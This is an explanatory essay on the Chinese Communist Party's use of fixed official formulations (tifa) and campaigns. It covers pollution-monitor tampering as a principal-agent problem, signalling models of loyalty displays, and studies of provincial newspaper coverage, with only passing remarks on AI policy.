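# Official formulations (tifa) and campaign-style mobilization in Chinese governance, and what they reveal about AI risk policy

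## What official formulations and campaigns are

The Chinese Communist Party governs partly through fixed phrases. When its leaders reach a political judgement or settle a policy, they put it in a short phrase that officials across the country repeat exactly. Such a phrase is called a *tifa* (提法), which historians of the party usually translate as "formulation". The party also governs through campaigns, in which it temporarily moves officials and money from ordinary business to a single goal. Mao Zedong, who led the party until his death in 1976, relied heavily on both methods, and both remain in use under Xi Jinping, its general secretary since 2012.

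### Party and state

China has a party hierarchy that makes decisions and a government hierarchy that administers them, and the two interlock from top to bottom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the top decision-making body is the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. Its members are part of the 23-member Politburo, whose members all belong to the 205-member Central Committee. The Central Committee holds a full meeting, or plenum, at least once a year. The party holds a national congress every five years, which hears a long political report. The next congress is due in the second half of 2027.

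China has 31 provincial-level governments below the centre, followed by cities, counties and townships. Each has a party committee whose secretary outranks the head of the government, so a provincial party secretary outranks the governor and a city's party secretary outranks the mayor. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* (2021) explains that a governor always serves as a deputy secretary of the provincial party committee too. The party also places a leading group of its own members inside ministries, courts and other state bodies to decide major questions and control appointments.

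*CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (Cao, 2026) reports that the party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025. Business Today's *China's CPC Members Grows To 101 Million As Of 2025* (2026) counts over 5.43 million primary-level organisations, the party's branches in workplaces and neighbourhoods. Most members hold no office. Those who carry out policy are cadres, party or state officials whose careers depend on evaluation by their superiors. A county party secretary who hopes for a job in the city, for example, has to satisfy the city's current leaders. The party's Organization Department trains cadres and assigns them to posts, and a separate discipline commission investigates them.

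### What the centre cannot see

Leaders of any organisation with this many levels have trouble knowing what the lower levels are doing. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has different interests and better information, so the principal cannot be sure that the agent is doing what it asked. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, treats party leaders as the principal and cadres as the agents.

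Air pollution data show the gap unusually clearly. Since 2005 the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, while also rewarding them for economic growth, which tends to worsen the air in industrial cities. For years each city's environmental bureau collected and reported its own pollution readings, and the central government did not check them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or record a lower number. From 2012, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time.

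Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact day each city made the switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles ten micrometres across or smaller, rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 per cent of the average after automation. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on those days, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. City-by-city estimates showed statistically significant underreporting in 33 of 74 cities, and it was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

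Automation narrowed the gap but did not close it. Local officials still ran the stations, and some of them sprayed water near the sensors or stuffed cotton into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government chose six private firms to run the stations instead. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities responded by giving business to the firm monitoring them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite data showed no such improvement. The pattern came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

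The evidence of collusion is weaker than the evidence of underreporting before automation. Lin Yang (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that a city might hire the firm already running its central stations for convenience. Yang also noted that satellite data with a resolution of ten kilometres cannot distinguish a false reading from a factory that has moved a few kilometres away from the monitor. But a contractor did help with tampering in at least one city, Linfen in Shanxi province. In 2018 the authorities there detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, over interference that had cut readings by 30 to 50 per cent.

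If the centre struggles to verify a number from a machine, it will struggle more to verify a claim such as "the county has reduced its financial risks". Officials' wording is much easier to check, because a superior can read a cadre's speech and see at once whether it contains the right phrase. This is one reason the party expects declarations of position (*biaotai*, 表态), public shows of support that officials usually make by repeating a leader's formulation.

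### Formulation, slogan and campaign

A formulation is a fixed phrase, authorised by party leaders, that states a political judgement or policy and that officials must repeat verbatim. One example is "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Cadres understand it to mean that national security now ranks equally with economic growth, which the party had put first for decades. The phrase has all four features that Wang uses to identify a formulation. It expresses a political judgement in set words. Its authority comes from the party's leaders, since the Central Committee endorsed it at its 2020 plenum. Party documents and newspapers carried it to the organisations that had to act on it. And it joins two aims that are in tension, a habit the party takes from Marxist dialectics, in which progress comes from resolving contradictions. The phrase is public, but its intended readers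 are officials, which partly explains why such phrases seem either vague or turgid to everyone else.

An ordinary slogan is also short and made for repetition, but it lacks that authority. In the early 1950s, when China was importing Soviet methods on a large scale, the phrase "technology leans to one side" (技术一边倒) circulated. In April 1953 the Central Committee instructed party committees, ministries and newspapers to replace it with "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union". An outsider would see little difference in policy between the two phrases, but the leaders had approved only the second.

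Chinese usage is looser than these definitions. The title of the 1953 instruction uses the compound "slogan *tifa*" for the phrase it condemns. In an essay in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, the anthropologist Robert Barnett counts six overlapping kinds of official expression, including formulations, slogans, the short names of policies and campaigns, and memory aids that local offices invent for themselves. How a phrase sounds is therefore a poor guide to its status, so a reader has to find out who authorised it.

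Unlike a formulation, a campaign consists of people and money. In campaign-style governance, the authorities temporarily suspend administrative routine to concentrate officials, funds and pressure on one goal. The "war on pollution" that began in 2013 is an example. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued an action plan that targeted excess capacity in coal, steel and cement and promoted large investments in pollution control. The switch to automatic monitoring was part of the same effort. 74 cities had to finish it by the start of 2013, another 116 by the start of 2014, and the remaining 177 by November 2014. The war on pollution does not fit the definition perfectly, because it lasted for years and left behind a permanent monitoring network, which is part of routine administration. But it concentrated people and money on one goal, as campaigns do. Its name was only a label for the activity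 itself, whereas a formulation can circulate for years with no campaign behind it.

### Language as a form of power

Western study of these phrases began in the 1950s. Li Chi, a researcher at the University of California, published a series on Chinese Communist terminology and wrote in 1956 that formulations stand out in a text "like the hard and dark knots of the bark of a tree". Foreigners could hardly enter China at the time, so scholars and intelligence analysts studied small changes of wording in the official press to try to infer what the leaders were doing. The work was tedious and the results were uncertain. In the 1970s, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency thought that subtle changes were often extremely significant, but they also complained that one catchphrase could mean different things at different times. When China opened to foreign researchers in the 1980s, many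 of them came to see the method as outdated.

In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics*, Michael Schoenhals (1992) argued that control of wording was itself an exercise of power. Cold War analysts had treated wording as a clue to something else, such as a quarrel among leaders or a coming change of policy. In the passages that Barnett quotes, Schoenhals calls formalised language "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state", and he locates that power in the routine circulars in which party offices tell editors and officials which terms are correct. He thought these circulars shaped the form of political discussion more than ideology did. Ideology was "ultimately secondary to the bureaucratic apparatus" that issued them and checked compliance. When leaders approved a formulation and called it scientific, they meant that they had judged it politically useful.

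An official who may discuss the economy only in approved terms must either argue for a different policy in terms that assume the current one, or use other words and make the dissent visible to everyone. Joseph Fewsmith, a political scientist whom Wang quotes, similarly says that party members who want a new policy must challenge the old formulation. There are also words that officials may not use at all. Qian Gang, in the China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012), sorted China's political vocabulary along a scale of colours, from the "deep red" of "class struggle" to a "deep blue" of prohibited terms such as "separation of powers".

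Schoenhals's later article, *Abandoned or Merely Lost in Translation?*, went further and credited this management of language in the 1980s and 1990s with helping China avoid a collapse like the Soviet Union's. That is a large claim, since China's fast economic growth in those years could also have helped. The 1992 thesis has a simpler problem. Strong leaders are better able to get their phrases adopted, so the spread of a formulation may only reflect power that came from elsewhere, such as control over appointments. Both readings can be partly right, and Wang's method needs only the weaker one: whatever the source of a leader's power, the official wording records what the leadership has agreed to tell its cadres. Wang thinks these records have become more important again under Xi, because foreign researchers have lost access to archives and policymaking institutions, and the party has tightened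 its control of the media.

### Bottom-line thinking and tail risk

Bottom-line thinking (底线思维) is Xi Jinping's instruction to officials to prepare for the worst case while working for the best. "Bottom line" here means the minimum acceptable outcome, not profit.

A tail risk is an outcome that is very unlikely but so harmful that it may justify large precautions. The usual way to quantify it is to calculate an expected loss, which is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. Imagine a city that floods in one year out of two, at a cost of 200 million yuan each time. A dam upstream has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting in any given year, which would cause 500 billion yuan in damage.

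- Ordinary flooding: 0.5 × 200 million = 100 million yuan a year
- Dam failure: 0.001 × 500 billion = 500 million yuan a year

By this measure, the dam is five times as large a problem, even though most residents will never see it fail. Spending 300 million yuan a year on the dam would be worthwhile if it removed the danger, but someone has to decide to spend the money. A party secretary who serves for five years has about a 99.5 per cent chance of moving on before the dam fails, even if he does nothing about it, and his superiors will see the cost of any work in every annual budget.

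Bottom-line thinking and attention to tail risk overlap, but an official can have one without the other. Xi tells officials to prepare for the worst case but doesn't specify how likely or unlikely that case should be, so a cadre who prepares for a flood that comes every other year can fairly claim to have followed his instruction.

These definitions raise two questions. The first is whether money, staff and restraint follow when Chinese leaders adopt a phrase about preventing some danger, or mainly more repetition of the phrase. The second is what the use of such phrases about artificial intelligence shows. Sceptics will say that officials use bottom-line language about everything, so its use for AI reflects no judgement about rare disasters. The rival view is that the leaders chose those words for AI because they had begun to weigh such disasters.

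## How a formulation is chosen, announced and recognised

### From draft to approval

Most major formulations begin in the draft of a central document, such as a congress report or a plenum decision. Party leaders choose a drafting team and give it instructions. The team researches the subject and writes a text, and leaders and other interested officials comment on it at length. The responsible body, usually the Politburo, then approves the document and sends it out. Wang takes this sequence from Wu Guoguang, a political scientist who once worked inside the system. For a congress report, the revisions last about a year, and party leaders and research teams submit several thousand suggested changes. Officials treat the final text as authoritative because so many leaders have had to agree to it.

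Most of the argument over wording happens in internal channels (*neibu*, 内部), restricted documents that circulate within particular party offices. Each office has its own distribution list, so no single network reaches every party member. Members can dispute a proposal in these channels because the public will not see them do it. An early study by Schoenhals described one such channel, *Neibu Cankao* ("Internal Reference"), a bulletin of domestic news that Xinhua, the state news agency, published twice a day for the political elite. Open channels (*gongkai*, 公开), such as newspapers and state television, carry what the leaders have settled, so outsiders usually see the result of a debate and have to guess how it unfolded.

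The political reform group of 1986 is an exception, because two participants, Wu Guoguang and Wu Wei, later described its work in public. The party had asked the group to plan how to separate the party from the government. Its members first agreed on the motive, method and aim of the reform. They then decided they needed a single phrase to sum it up, and debated candidates for two days before settling on "building a socialist democracy" (建设社会主义民主政治). The phrase went into the report to the next party congress, in 1987. Both men were recalling these events years later, but Wu Guoguang was well placed to judge how much wording mattered. He also worked on the editorial and commentary desk of the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, from 1985 to 1989, according to the University of Victoria's page on his career, *Guoguang Wu*.

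A formulation can survive for decades after leaders have given up the policy it once stood for. David Bandurski's October 2022 essay *Buzzword Babble* traced "political reform" (政治体制改革) through the congress reports. The term appeared in every report from 1987 to 2017, but Xi left it out in 2022. He kept the words "socialist democratic politics" (社会主义民主政治), which come from the phrase the group chose, and used them to describe the system China already has.

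Some phrases start outside the drafting teams, in papers that Party leaders commission from institutions such as the Central Party School, which trains senior cadres. Military academies advise the armed forces' leadership in the same way. For example, a 2013 military textbook set the goal of a "world-class air force", and air force theorists promoted the same idea in 2014. In early 2016 Xi called on all the armed forces to become a "world-class military" (世界一流军队), and he put the phrase in his 2017 congress report. Wang thinks Xi's phrase very likely came from the air force research. The similar wording and the order of the dates support this view, but "world-class" is a common expression, so two groups of officials could also have borrowed it independently.

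### Announcement and the ranking of articles

Once leaders have approved a phrase, they have to tell party members what it is and how to understand it, and they do some of this through internal publications. In 1983 a party school in Xinjiang circulated a digest titled "Some New Tifa from Documents of the 12th Party Congress", which listed and explained the new phrases. The army newspaper's press had already printed the list in an internal periodical, and a local party office later copied it for propaganda departments. These bulletins may no longer exist, but Wang is almost certain that the party still has internal publications like them.

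The *People's Daily* does the same job in public. Wu Guoguang called the paper a "vehicle of command", whose staff receive the leaders' message and make sure that nobody misinterprets it. In November 2013, it published a list of nine new formulations from that month's plenum, with comments on each. Xinhua also publishes such lists after party congresses. Their coverage overlaps, but Xinhua focuses more on government business and the *People's Daily* more on party doctrine.

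The most authoritative articles in the *People's Daily* are editorials (社论), which the paper's Editorial Department writes, followed by commentator articles (评论员文章). Both express views that the Central Committee has approved. Ordinary articles, including those that officials sign with their own names, rank below them. Other party newspapers seem to follow the same order. Pen names make this ranking harder to apply. "Ren Zhongping" looks like a person's name, but the *People's Daily* uses it for especially authoritative pieces aimed at general readers. The paper uses "Zhong Sheng" for authoritative and often alarmist articles on international affairs.

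Signing an article with a real name usually lowers its authority, because it ties the view to one person. In 2015 Qu Qingshan, who directed the Central Committee's party history office, wrote an account of how the party's phrases about national rejuvenation had developed. But he published it under his own name in the *Beijing Daily*, which belongs to the city's party committee. Wang therefore reads it as an influential opinion that the leadership may well have shared, not as a statement of the party's position.

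Signed articles can also appear before a decision. In September 2008, shortly before a plenum, a vice president of the Central Party School wrote a long article on political reform for the *Beijing Daily*, and other newspapers and websites featured it prominently. In *Public opinion preparation begins for the next CCP session*, Bandurski (2008) saw the article as part of "preparing public opinion" (舆论准备), but admitted that almost nobody could tell what the preparation was for.

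The amount of coverage is another clue, though an ambiguous one. Wen Jiabao, then premier, repeatedly called for political reform in 2010, and party media gave his remarks little attention. When he did so again in September 2011, Xinhua distributed the full text of his speech. China Media Project's *Reading behind Wen's recent remarks on reform* (2011) suggested that he might have won more support among top leaders. "Political reform" returned to a section heading in the 2012 congress report, which fits that reading, but the 2017 report mentioned it only once and the 2022 report did not mention it. Wider coverage in 2011 may have reflected real support at the time without indicating what the next leadership would do.

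### Wang's four marks

Party media often publish lists of new formulations, but they have never published a definition. Wang's four marks are an attempt to supply one.

The first mark of a formulation is that it expresses a political judgement in fixed words. Until 2013, the party held that markets played a "fundamental role" (基础性作用) in allocating resources. The Central Committee then changed this to a "decisive role" (决定性作用), to rule out the idea that it would allow excessive state interference. Replacing one adjective changed the stated policy, so "decisive role" has this mark. The word "democracy" (民主) lacks it on its own because it expresses no particular judgement. In Xi's 2022 report, Bandurski found the word in "democratic centralism", a Leninist principle of party organisation, and in "the democratization of international relations", which is about reducing Western dominance abroad.

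A phrase that states a judgement can still be rejected for its wording. In 2019 Zhang Zhiming, of the Central Party School, explained to a student why it was wrong to say that the party had "transformed from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". The approved version is a much longer sentence about a party that led the people's struggle for power and now governs for the long term, and Zhang said nobody should shorten it. The former leaders Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao had both used a short version. Holly Snape, a scholar of party documents whom Wang cites, links the correction to a change of policy under Xi, with the party now insisting that it is still revolutionary as well as governing.

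Wang's second mark is a clear line of authority to the party's leaders. "World-class military" has one, since Xi announced the phrase and then put it in a congress report. "Technology leans to one side", the slogan that the Central Committee told officials to stop using in 1953, lacked one. Leaders can also withdraw their authority. "Taking class struggle as the key link" (以阶级斗争为纲) was a high-level formulation during the Cultural Revolution, but party leaders now call it erroneous. Local committees and branches of the armed forces sometimes coin phrases for their own plans, and Wang advises caution about these until the central authorities or the local propaganda department endorse them. *The Use of So-Called as a Propaganda Device in China* (2025) describes how official writers mark ideas they reject by putting "so-called" (所谓) in front and usually adding ironic quotation marks.

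A formulation needs distribution as well as authority, because it cannot direct party organisations it never reaches. The party spreads formulations through regular study sessions. Rules from 2017 oblige every party committee to hold group sessions, and ordinary members must attend sessions at least once a quarter. After the 2022 congress, a party branch at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, required its members to learn the new formulations in Xi's report. "Integrated approach to development and security" has its own chapter in an official study guide on national security, which appears in English as the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integrated Planning of Development and Security*. In contrast, party media did not widely spread "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重) when Xi, as general secretary, used it in May 2014.

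Finally, a formulation describes or resolves a contradiction between two aims. The word *tongchou* (统筹), "plan as an integrated whole", often signals this. Translators tend to write "coordinate", which Wang considers too weak because the Chinese word implies merging two things into one plan. The party's phrase for its Covid policy, "taking an integrated approach to epidemic prevention and control and economic and social development", clearly meets this criterion. "World-class military" doesn't seem to, since it names only one goal, yet Wang counts it as a formulation.

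Contradiction is therefore better treated as a common feature than as a requirement. Wang calls the list preliminary and writes that "almost all" formulations conform to it. In practice, authority and distribution are the most useful features for recognising a formulation, because a reader can check both in published documents. But a phrase may acquire them long after a leader first uses it.

### "Integrated approach to development and security"

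The party has put economic growth first since Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao and said in 1992 that "development is the fixed principle". In 2002 Jiang Zemin made the ranking explicit with the formulation that development must be the party's "top priority for governance and national rejuvenation". Every congress report since has contained some version of it.

Xi began to propose a different ranking in 2014 and tried several wordings. In April he introduced a broad concept of national security that included the economy and society, and called development "the foundation of security" and security "the prerequisite for development". In May he spoke of "equal emphasis" on the two. In November, at a conference on foreign affairs, he called for an "integrated approach to the two major issues of development and security" (统筹发展安全两件大事). None of these wordings spread widely in party media.

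The party's collective documents kept to the old ranking. The Central Committee's plenum communiqué of October 2015 put development first and mentioned security without ranking it, and the five-year plan that followed in March 2016 also put development first. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State* notes that Xi's new phrases appeared in these years only in security documents or in the security sections of general ones, such as the 2017 congress report. It also notes that Xi himself went back to the older language about growth in several major speeches.

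The leadership adopted the phrase in its final form, 统筹发展和安全, at the October 2020 plenum. In December Xi told a Politburo study session, where top leaders hear a lecture and receive his instructions, that the party must place equal emphasis on development and security. He had used almost the same words in May 2014. On 31 December the *People's Daily* carried a signed article by Chen Wenqing, then head of China's main intelligence agency. Chen compared development and security to "the two wheels on a cart" and repeated Xi's line from April 2014 about foundation and prerequisite. The new five-year plan, published in March 2021, devoted a section to integrating development and security.

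The Center for Strategic Translation points out that the decision gave security officials like Chen a larger part in economic planning, so he was not a neutral source on what the phrase would mean in practice. His article is still good evidence that the phrase had won approval.

Wang searched a database of Chinese newspapers for the final wording and found one reference in 2014 and none in 2015 or 2016. There were 47 in 2017, when the phrase appeared in the congress report, then 54 in 2018 and 40 in 2019. The number jumped to 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021, about 40 times the 2019 figure. The Center for Strategic Translation describes adoption as speeding up from 2018, but these counts were flat until the plenum. They fit a sudden official launch better than a gradual rise in popularity.

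The early zeros are for the final formulation only, and the figures do not show how often newspapers printed variants of it. Xi's wording of November 2014, for example, lacks the character 和 ("and") between "development" and "security", so a search for the exact phrase of 2020 would miss it.

Wang interprets the six-year gap as resistance. Since superiors expect declarations of position, cadres who do not repeat a leader's phrase may be quietly refusing. But he concedes that nobody could have concluded this in 2014. A new phrase that few people repeated might then have been an experiment, an idea still in preparation, or a remark that Xi never meant everyone to repeat. The silence looked like a gap only in 2020, when cadres began repeating the phrase.

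Party authors describe a smoother process. Liu, in *Research on the Fundamental Connotations, Historical Logic, and Practical Paths*, describes continuous refinement of the relationship between development and security since 2012 and doesn't mention a dispute. Wang warns that the party likes to present its policies as the product of foresight and continuity, so Liu's account is weak evidence that everyone agreed. Slow refinement is still possible, as are explanations other than refinement or resistance.

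By 2020, China's growth had slowed, some Belt and Road projects abroad were in trouble, and the United States had started a trade war. The Center for Strategic Translation suggests that these problems may have convinced officials who had cared mainly about growth to take security more seriously. *Beijing's National Security Strategy After the 20th Communist Party Congress*, a seminar report from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly connects the rise of security to the threats Beijing perceived, including American technology sanctions. On this reading, events changed officials' minds without Xi having to persuade them.

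Personnel changes could also explain the timing. A general secretary gains power with each year in office, as he replaces cadres who rose under other leaders with his own. This is consistent with resistance, since Xi may have had to wait for the people who disagreed with him to leave, but also with older officials simply continuing to use the language they had learned.

The party's calendar was probably also a factor. Five-year plans are among the most authoritative places to rank the party's priorities, and work on the plan for 2016 to 2020 was well under way within a year of Xi's November 2014 speech. If he missed that plan, he would have to wait until 2020 for the next one. The calendar cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Xi had an earlier opportunity at the 2017 congress, where he used the phrase in the security section of his report and kept development as the first priority.

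The strongest evidence of resistance is that the 2015 and 2016 documents reaffirmed the rival ranking, but Xi reaffirmed it too, which is the strongest evidence against resistance. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the leadership did not collectively endorse his proposal until 2020. It is much less certain whether particular leaders opposed it, and the papers that could settle the question are in the internal channels.

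The change was also smaller than some observers expected. In October 2022 Bloomberg published an article headlined "Xi May Drop 'Development First' Slogan at China's Party Congress", which Wang cites when admitting his own errors of interpretation. But Xi kept the slogan, slightly revised, in his report to the congress that month. Party writers now call development the "first priority" (第一要务) and security the "top priority" (头等大事), and say the integrated approach unites the two.

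### Catchphrases in 2.5 million texts

A single case cannot establish whether small changes of wording usually matter. The political scientist Yin Yuan studied this question in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a dissertation at the University of California, San Diego. Yuan collected 2.5 million ideological texts from 1921 to 2019 and wrote a program that extracted 25,776 phrases by looking for matching strings of characters. Yuan calls these phrases catchphrases and treats them as equivalent to *tifa*.

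Yuan then compared five pairs of nearly identical phrases and found that seemingly trivial changes of wording significantly shifted their political position. Yuan measured this position with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to each word or phrase based on the words that usually appear near it. If one version of a phrase often appeared near "competition" and "private firms", and another near "planning" and "state-owned firms", the program would place the first closer to the market end of a scale from state to market. Yuan used that scale and two others, which ran from concentrated to collective leadership and from authoritarian to democratic values.

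Survey evidence in Yuan's dissertation suggests that political elites recognise these subtle shifts, while most of the public misses them. In a University of Chicago thesis, Duoji Jiang found a related difference in state media texts from 2007 to 2022. Outlets for elite readers used richer, more technical and less emotional language than outlets for mass audiences.

Yuan's results support the idea that exact wording carries information, but the 25,776 catchphrases probably include ordinary slogans as well as formulations in Wang's sense, because string matching finds phrases that many writers repeat without identifying who authorised them. Embeddings can show that writers use two versions of a phrase in different contexts, but not that anyone intended the difference as a signal. The texts also end in 2019, just before the party launched its new formulation on development and security.

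The catchphrase research has not yet appeared in a journal. Yuan's publication list in mid-2026 included it only as a dissertation, and Yuan's CV lists two working papers based on it. Yuan's journal articles, all co-authored, are about other subjects. A 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measured verbatim copying of government-written text in more than 700 Chinese publications, and a 2026 article in *Nature* studied the influence of state media on large language models.

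Yuan and Wang also differ about what the open channels contain. Wang thinks leaders mostly argue in internal papers and then publish what they have agreed. Yuan thinks catchphrases also let members of the elite signal disagreements to one another in public without looking divided to everyone else. If Yuan is right, the officials who kept writing "first priority" after 2014 may have been taking a side in front of their colleagues without most newspaper readers noticing.

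## How repeating a formulation tests officials' loyalty

### Call and response

An official who hears a new formulation from a top leader can repeat it, keep quiet, or promote a different phrase. In *Slogan Politics* (2020), a book about China's foreign policy concepts, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng writes that an important new slogan obliges other political actors to show whether they support it. Wang describes the result as a cycle of call and response. The leader speaks, and cadres answer with declarations of position (*biaotai*) in speeches, newspaper articles and internal papers.

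Promoting a different phrase is the boldest choice. Deng Xiaoping did this in 1978. He broke with Mao's judgement that the world was in an age of "war and revolution", and a plenum declared "peace and development" the theme of the times. Other leaders kept disputing the change, and the new phrase did not enter a congress report until 1987. Open opposition of this kind has been extremely rare since Jiang Zemin's time.

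Silence is safer but still risky. The party has no tradition of loyal opposition, so Wang interprets anything short of loud endorsement as a form of defiance. If senior leaders keep a phrase out of a plenum communiqué, a county official can safely omit it too and use the communiqué's wording instead. Wang thinks this happened to Xi's early phrases on development and security, though silence can have innocent explanations.

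If repeating a phrase is a response, the number of people who repeat it matters more than how often one person says it. Many foreign analysts noticed that the word "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and some inferred that security now mattered more than diplomacy or the Belt and Road. Wang objects that a count within one document cannot show whether anyone responded. The *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, warned its readers against this kind of counting in 2012.

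Most cadres do repeat the phrase. Xueguang Zhou, in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, explains why they have so little choice. In the bureaucracies that the sociologist Max Weber described, written rules constrain officials but also protect them from their superiors. Chinese officials depend much more on their superiors' personal judgement. They are therefore cautious in everyday work, but once they know what a superior wants, they carry it out eagerly, and often to excess. In the eighteenth century, the Qianlong emperor complained that if he was lenient in one or two cases, all his officials hurried to be lenient, and if he was strict, they all hurried to be strict.

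A local official whom Zhou met during fieldwork said that higher levels hand down many projects and tasks, and that an official has to refer to them when he reports on his work. If he describes a great deal of work but leaves out the designated tasks, "it is not a good report". He also has to get the words right. Zhang Zhiming, the party school teacher who corrected a student's shortened formulation in 2019, said that cadres who used the short version were violating party discipline.

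### When repetition reveals loyalty

Leaders want to know which officials are loyal, but they cannot observe loyalty directly. According to the economic theory of signalling, repeating a formulation can reveal loyalty only if doing so is more burdensome for disloyal officials than for loyal ones, because otherwise the disloyal will repeat it too.

Suppose a leader has 100 officials. Seventy are loyal and 30 secretly support a rival, but he doesn't know which. An official who repeats the leader's phrase gains the leader's trust, which is worth 10 points. A loyal official loses 2 points in time and dignity by repeating it, while a disloyal one loses 12 because the rival may hear about it and drop him. At first the leader does not punish silence, but later he does, and an official who stays silent then loses 5 points.

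| | Payoff from repeating | Payoff from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is safe, loyal official | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Repeats |
| Silence is safe, disloyal official | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Silence costs 5, loyal official | 10 − 2 = 8 | −5 | Repeats |
| Silence costs 5, disloyal official | 10 − 12 = −2 | −5 | Repeats |

When silence goes unpunished, the 70 loyal officials repeat the phrase and the other 30 don't, so the leader can tell them apart. If he punishes silence by more than 2 points, all 100 repeat it, and he knows only what he knew at the start, that any given official has a 70 per cent chance of being loyal. So a leader who insists that everyone declare a position gets obedience, but he can't learn who would have declared it freely.

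A superior learns even less from repetition about whether an official will act. Suppose carrying out the policy would take another 9 points from a loyal official, because he would have to move money from a road project that his own county wants. If his superior reads only the report, he gets 8 points for only repeating the phrase and 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 for repeating it and carrying out the policy, so he prefers only to repeat it, even though he is loyal. To find out who will act, the superior has to check something that requires officials to give up other things they want, such as a budget. Likewise, when a province repeats the centre's phrases about artificial intelligence, that is weak evidence that it will carry out the policy.

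### Evidence from provincial newspapers

Political scientist Victor Shih tested the signalling theory in a 2008 article, *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty*. He argued that praising a leader in public carried two risks for an official. After Mao's death the party developed norms against personality cults, so colleagues might despise a flatterer. And an official who had grovelled to one patron was unlikely to find a place in a rival coalition if that patron fell. A leader could therefore believe a follower who was willing to take these risks.

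Shih counted articles mentioning the "Three Represents" (三个代表), Jiang Zemin's doctrine about whom the party stands for, in the official newspapers of 22 provinces from 2000 to 2004. Provincial leaders closely supervise these papers, so the number of articles is a reasonable measure of their enthusiasm. After accounting for each province's wealth, its dependence on central government money and its leaders' experience in propaganda work, Shih found that papers in provinces led by Jiang's protégés published more of these articles. He concluded that the campaign helped Jiang monitor his followers' loyalty.

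The opposite pattern appeared under Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao. Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* (2016) applied much the same method to 30 provincial-level newspapers from 2005 to 2012. The average paper mentioned Hu's main formulation, the "Scientific Outlook on Development" (科学发展观), in 459 articles a year. Other things being equal, a paper published about 23 per cent fewer such articles if its province's party secretary or governor was a protégé of Hu.

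Zeng suggests that protégés had less need to flatter their patron because they could show loyalty in other ways, such as by voting with him in the Central Committee or protecting his family's businesses. Officials without such ties had few other chances to win his favour. In the example above, a trusted protégé might gain only 1 point from repeating the phrase and lose 2, so he stays silent even though he is loyal, while an ambitious outsider repeats it.

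The two leaders also introduced their phrases at different points in their careers. Jiang promoted the Three Represents near the end of his term, when outsiders could not be sure he would stay powerful enough to reward them for repeating it. Hu was starting out, so outsiders had much more to gain from repeating his phrase. According to Qian, the Central Committee formally introduced Hu's formulation in September 2004, just as Jiang was giving up his last major post, and Jiang's began to fade.

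Zeng's result is less certain than the percentage makes it seem. It appeared when he asked whether a province had any leader tied to Hu, but not when he counted how many of its two top leaders had such ties. He also scored newspapers by how many standard deviations they were from each year's average, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Zeng found a larger drop, about 44 per cent, in coverage of the Three Represents in provinces run by Jiang's associates. But those provinces made up only 16 of his 240 observations, and Jiang had already retired.

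Even so, both studies support the view that officials repeat phrases strategically. If ties to a patron made no difference, neither pattern should have appeared. The results also show that enthusiasm is hard to interpret, since the official who repeats a phrase most may be a loyal follower or someone hoping to become one.

Both data sets end by 2012, and Xi has asked for far more participation than his predecessors did. Mittelstaedt (2023), in *Party-Building through Ideological Campaigns under Xi Jinping*, counts five ideological campaigns between 2013 and 2021, compared with two under Hu and one each under Deng and Jiang. The second stage of the 2013–14 campaign alone involved 68 million party members. Mittelstaedt thinks such campaigns bind members to the party centre and crowd out competing ideas, which is a different purpose from identifying who is loyal. Participation can't reveal much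 about any one member's loyalty when tens of millions of people have to take part.

### Propaganda as a display of strength

Universal repetition may still be useful to a leader because it shows people that he has the organisation to make a whole country repeat a dull phrase. Haifeng Huang, another political scientist, made this argument in a 2015 article, *Propaganda as Signaling*, and tested it on students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses.

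The students disliked the courses. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about the article, reports that only 8 per cent said they studied for them even somewhat actively. Huang compared how much of the propaganda students remembered with what they thought of the government, holding constant their academic standing, family income and party membership. Those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

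The blog's author accepted the general idea but wondered whether the real cause was that abler students judge the government's strength more accurately. A reply signed "HF" quoted the article's answer, that students of similar academic standing paid different amounts of attention for incidental reasons. That addresses ability but not temperament, since a cautious student might both memorise the lectures and avoid protests even if the lectures taught him nothing about the state.

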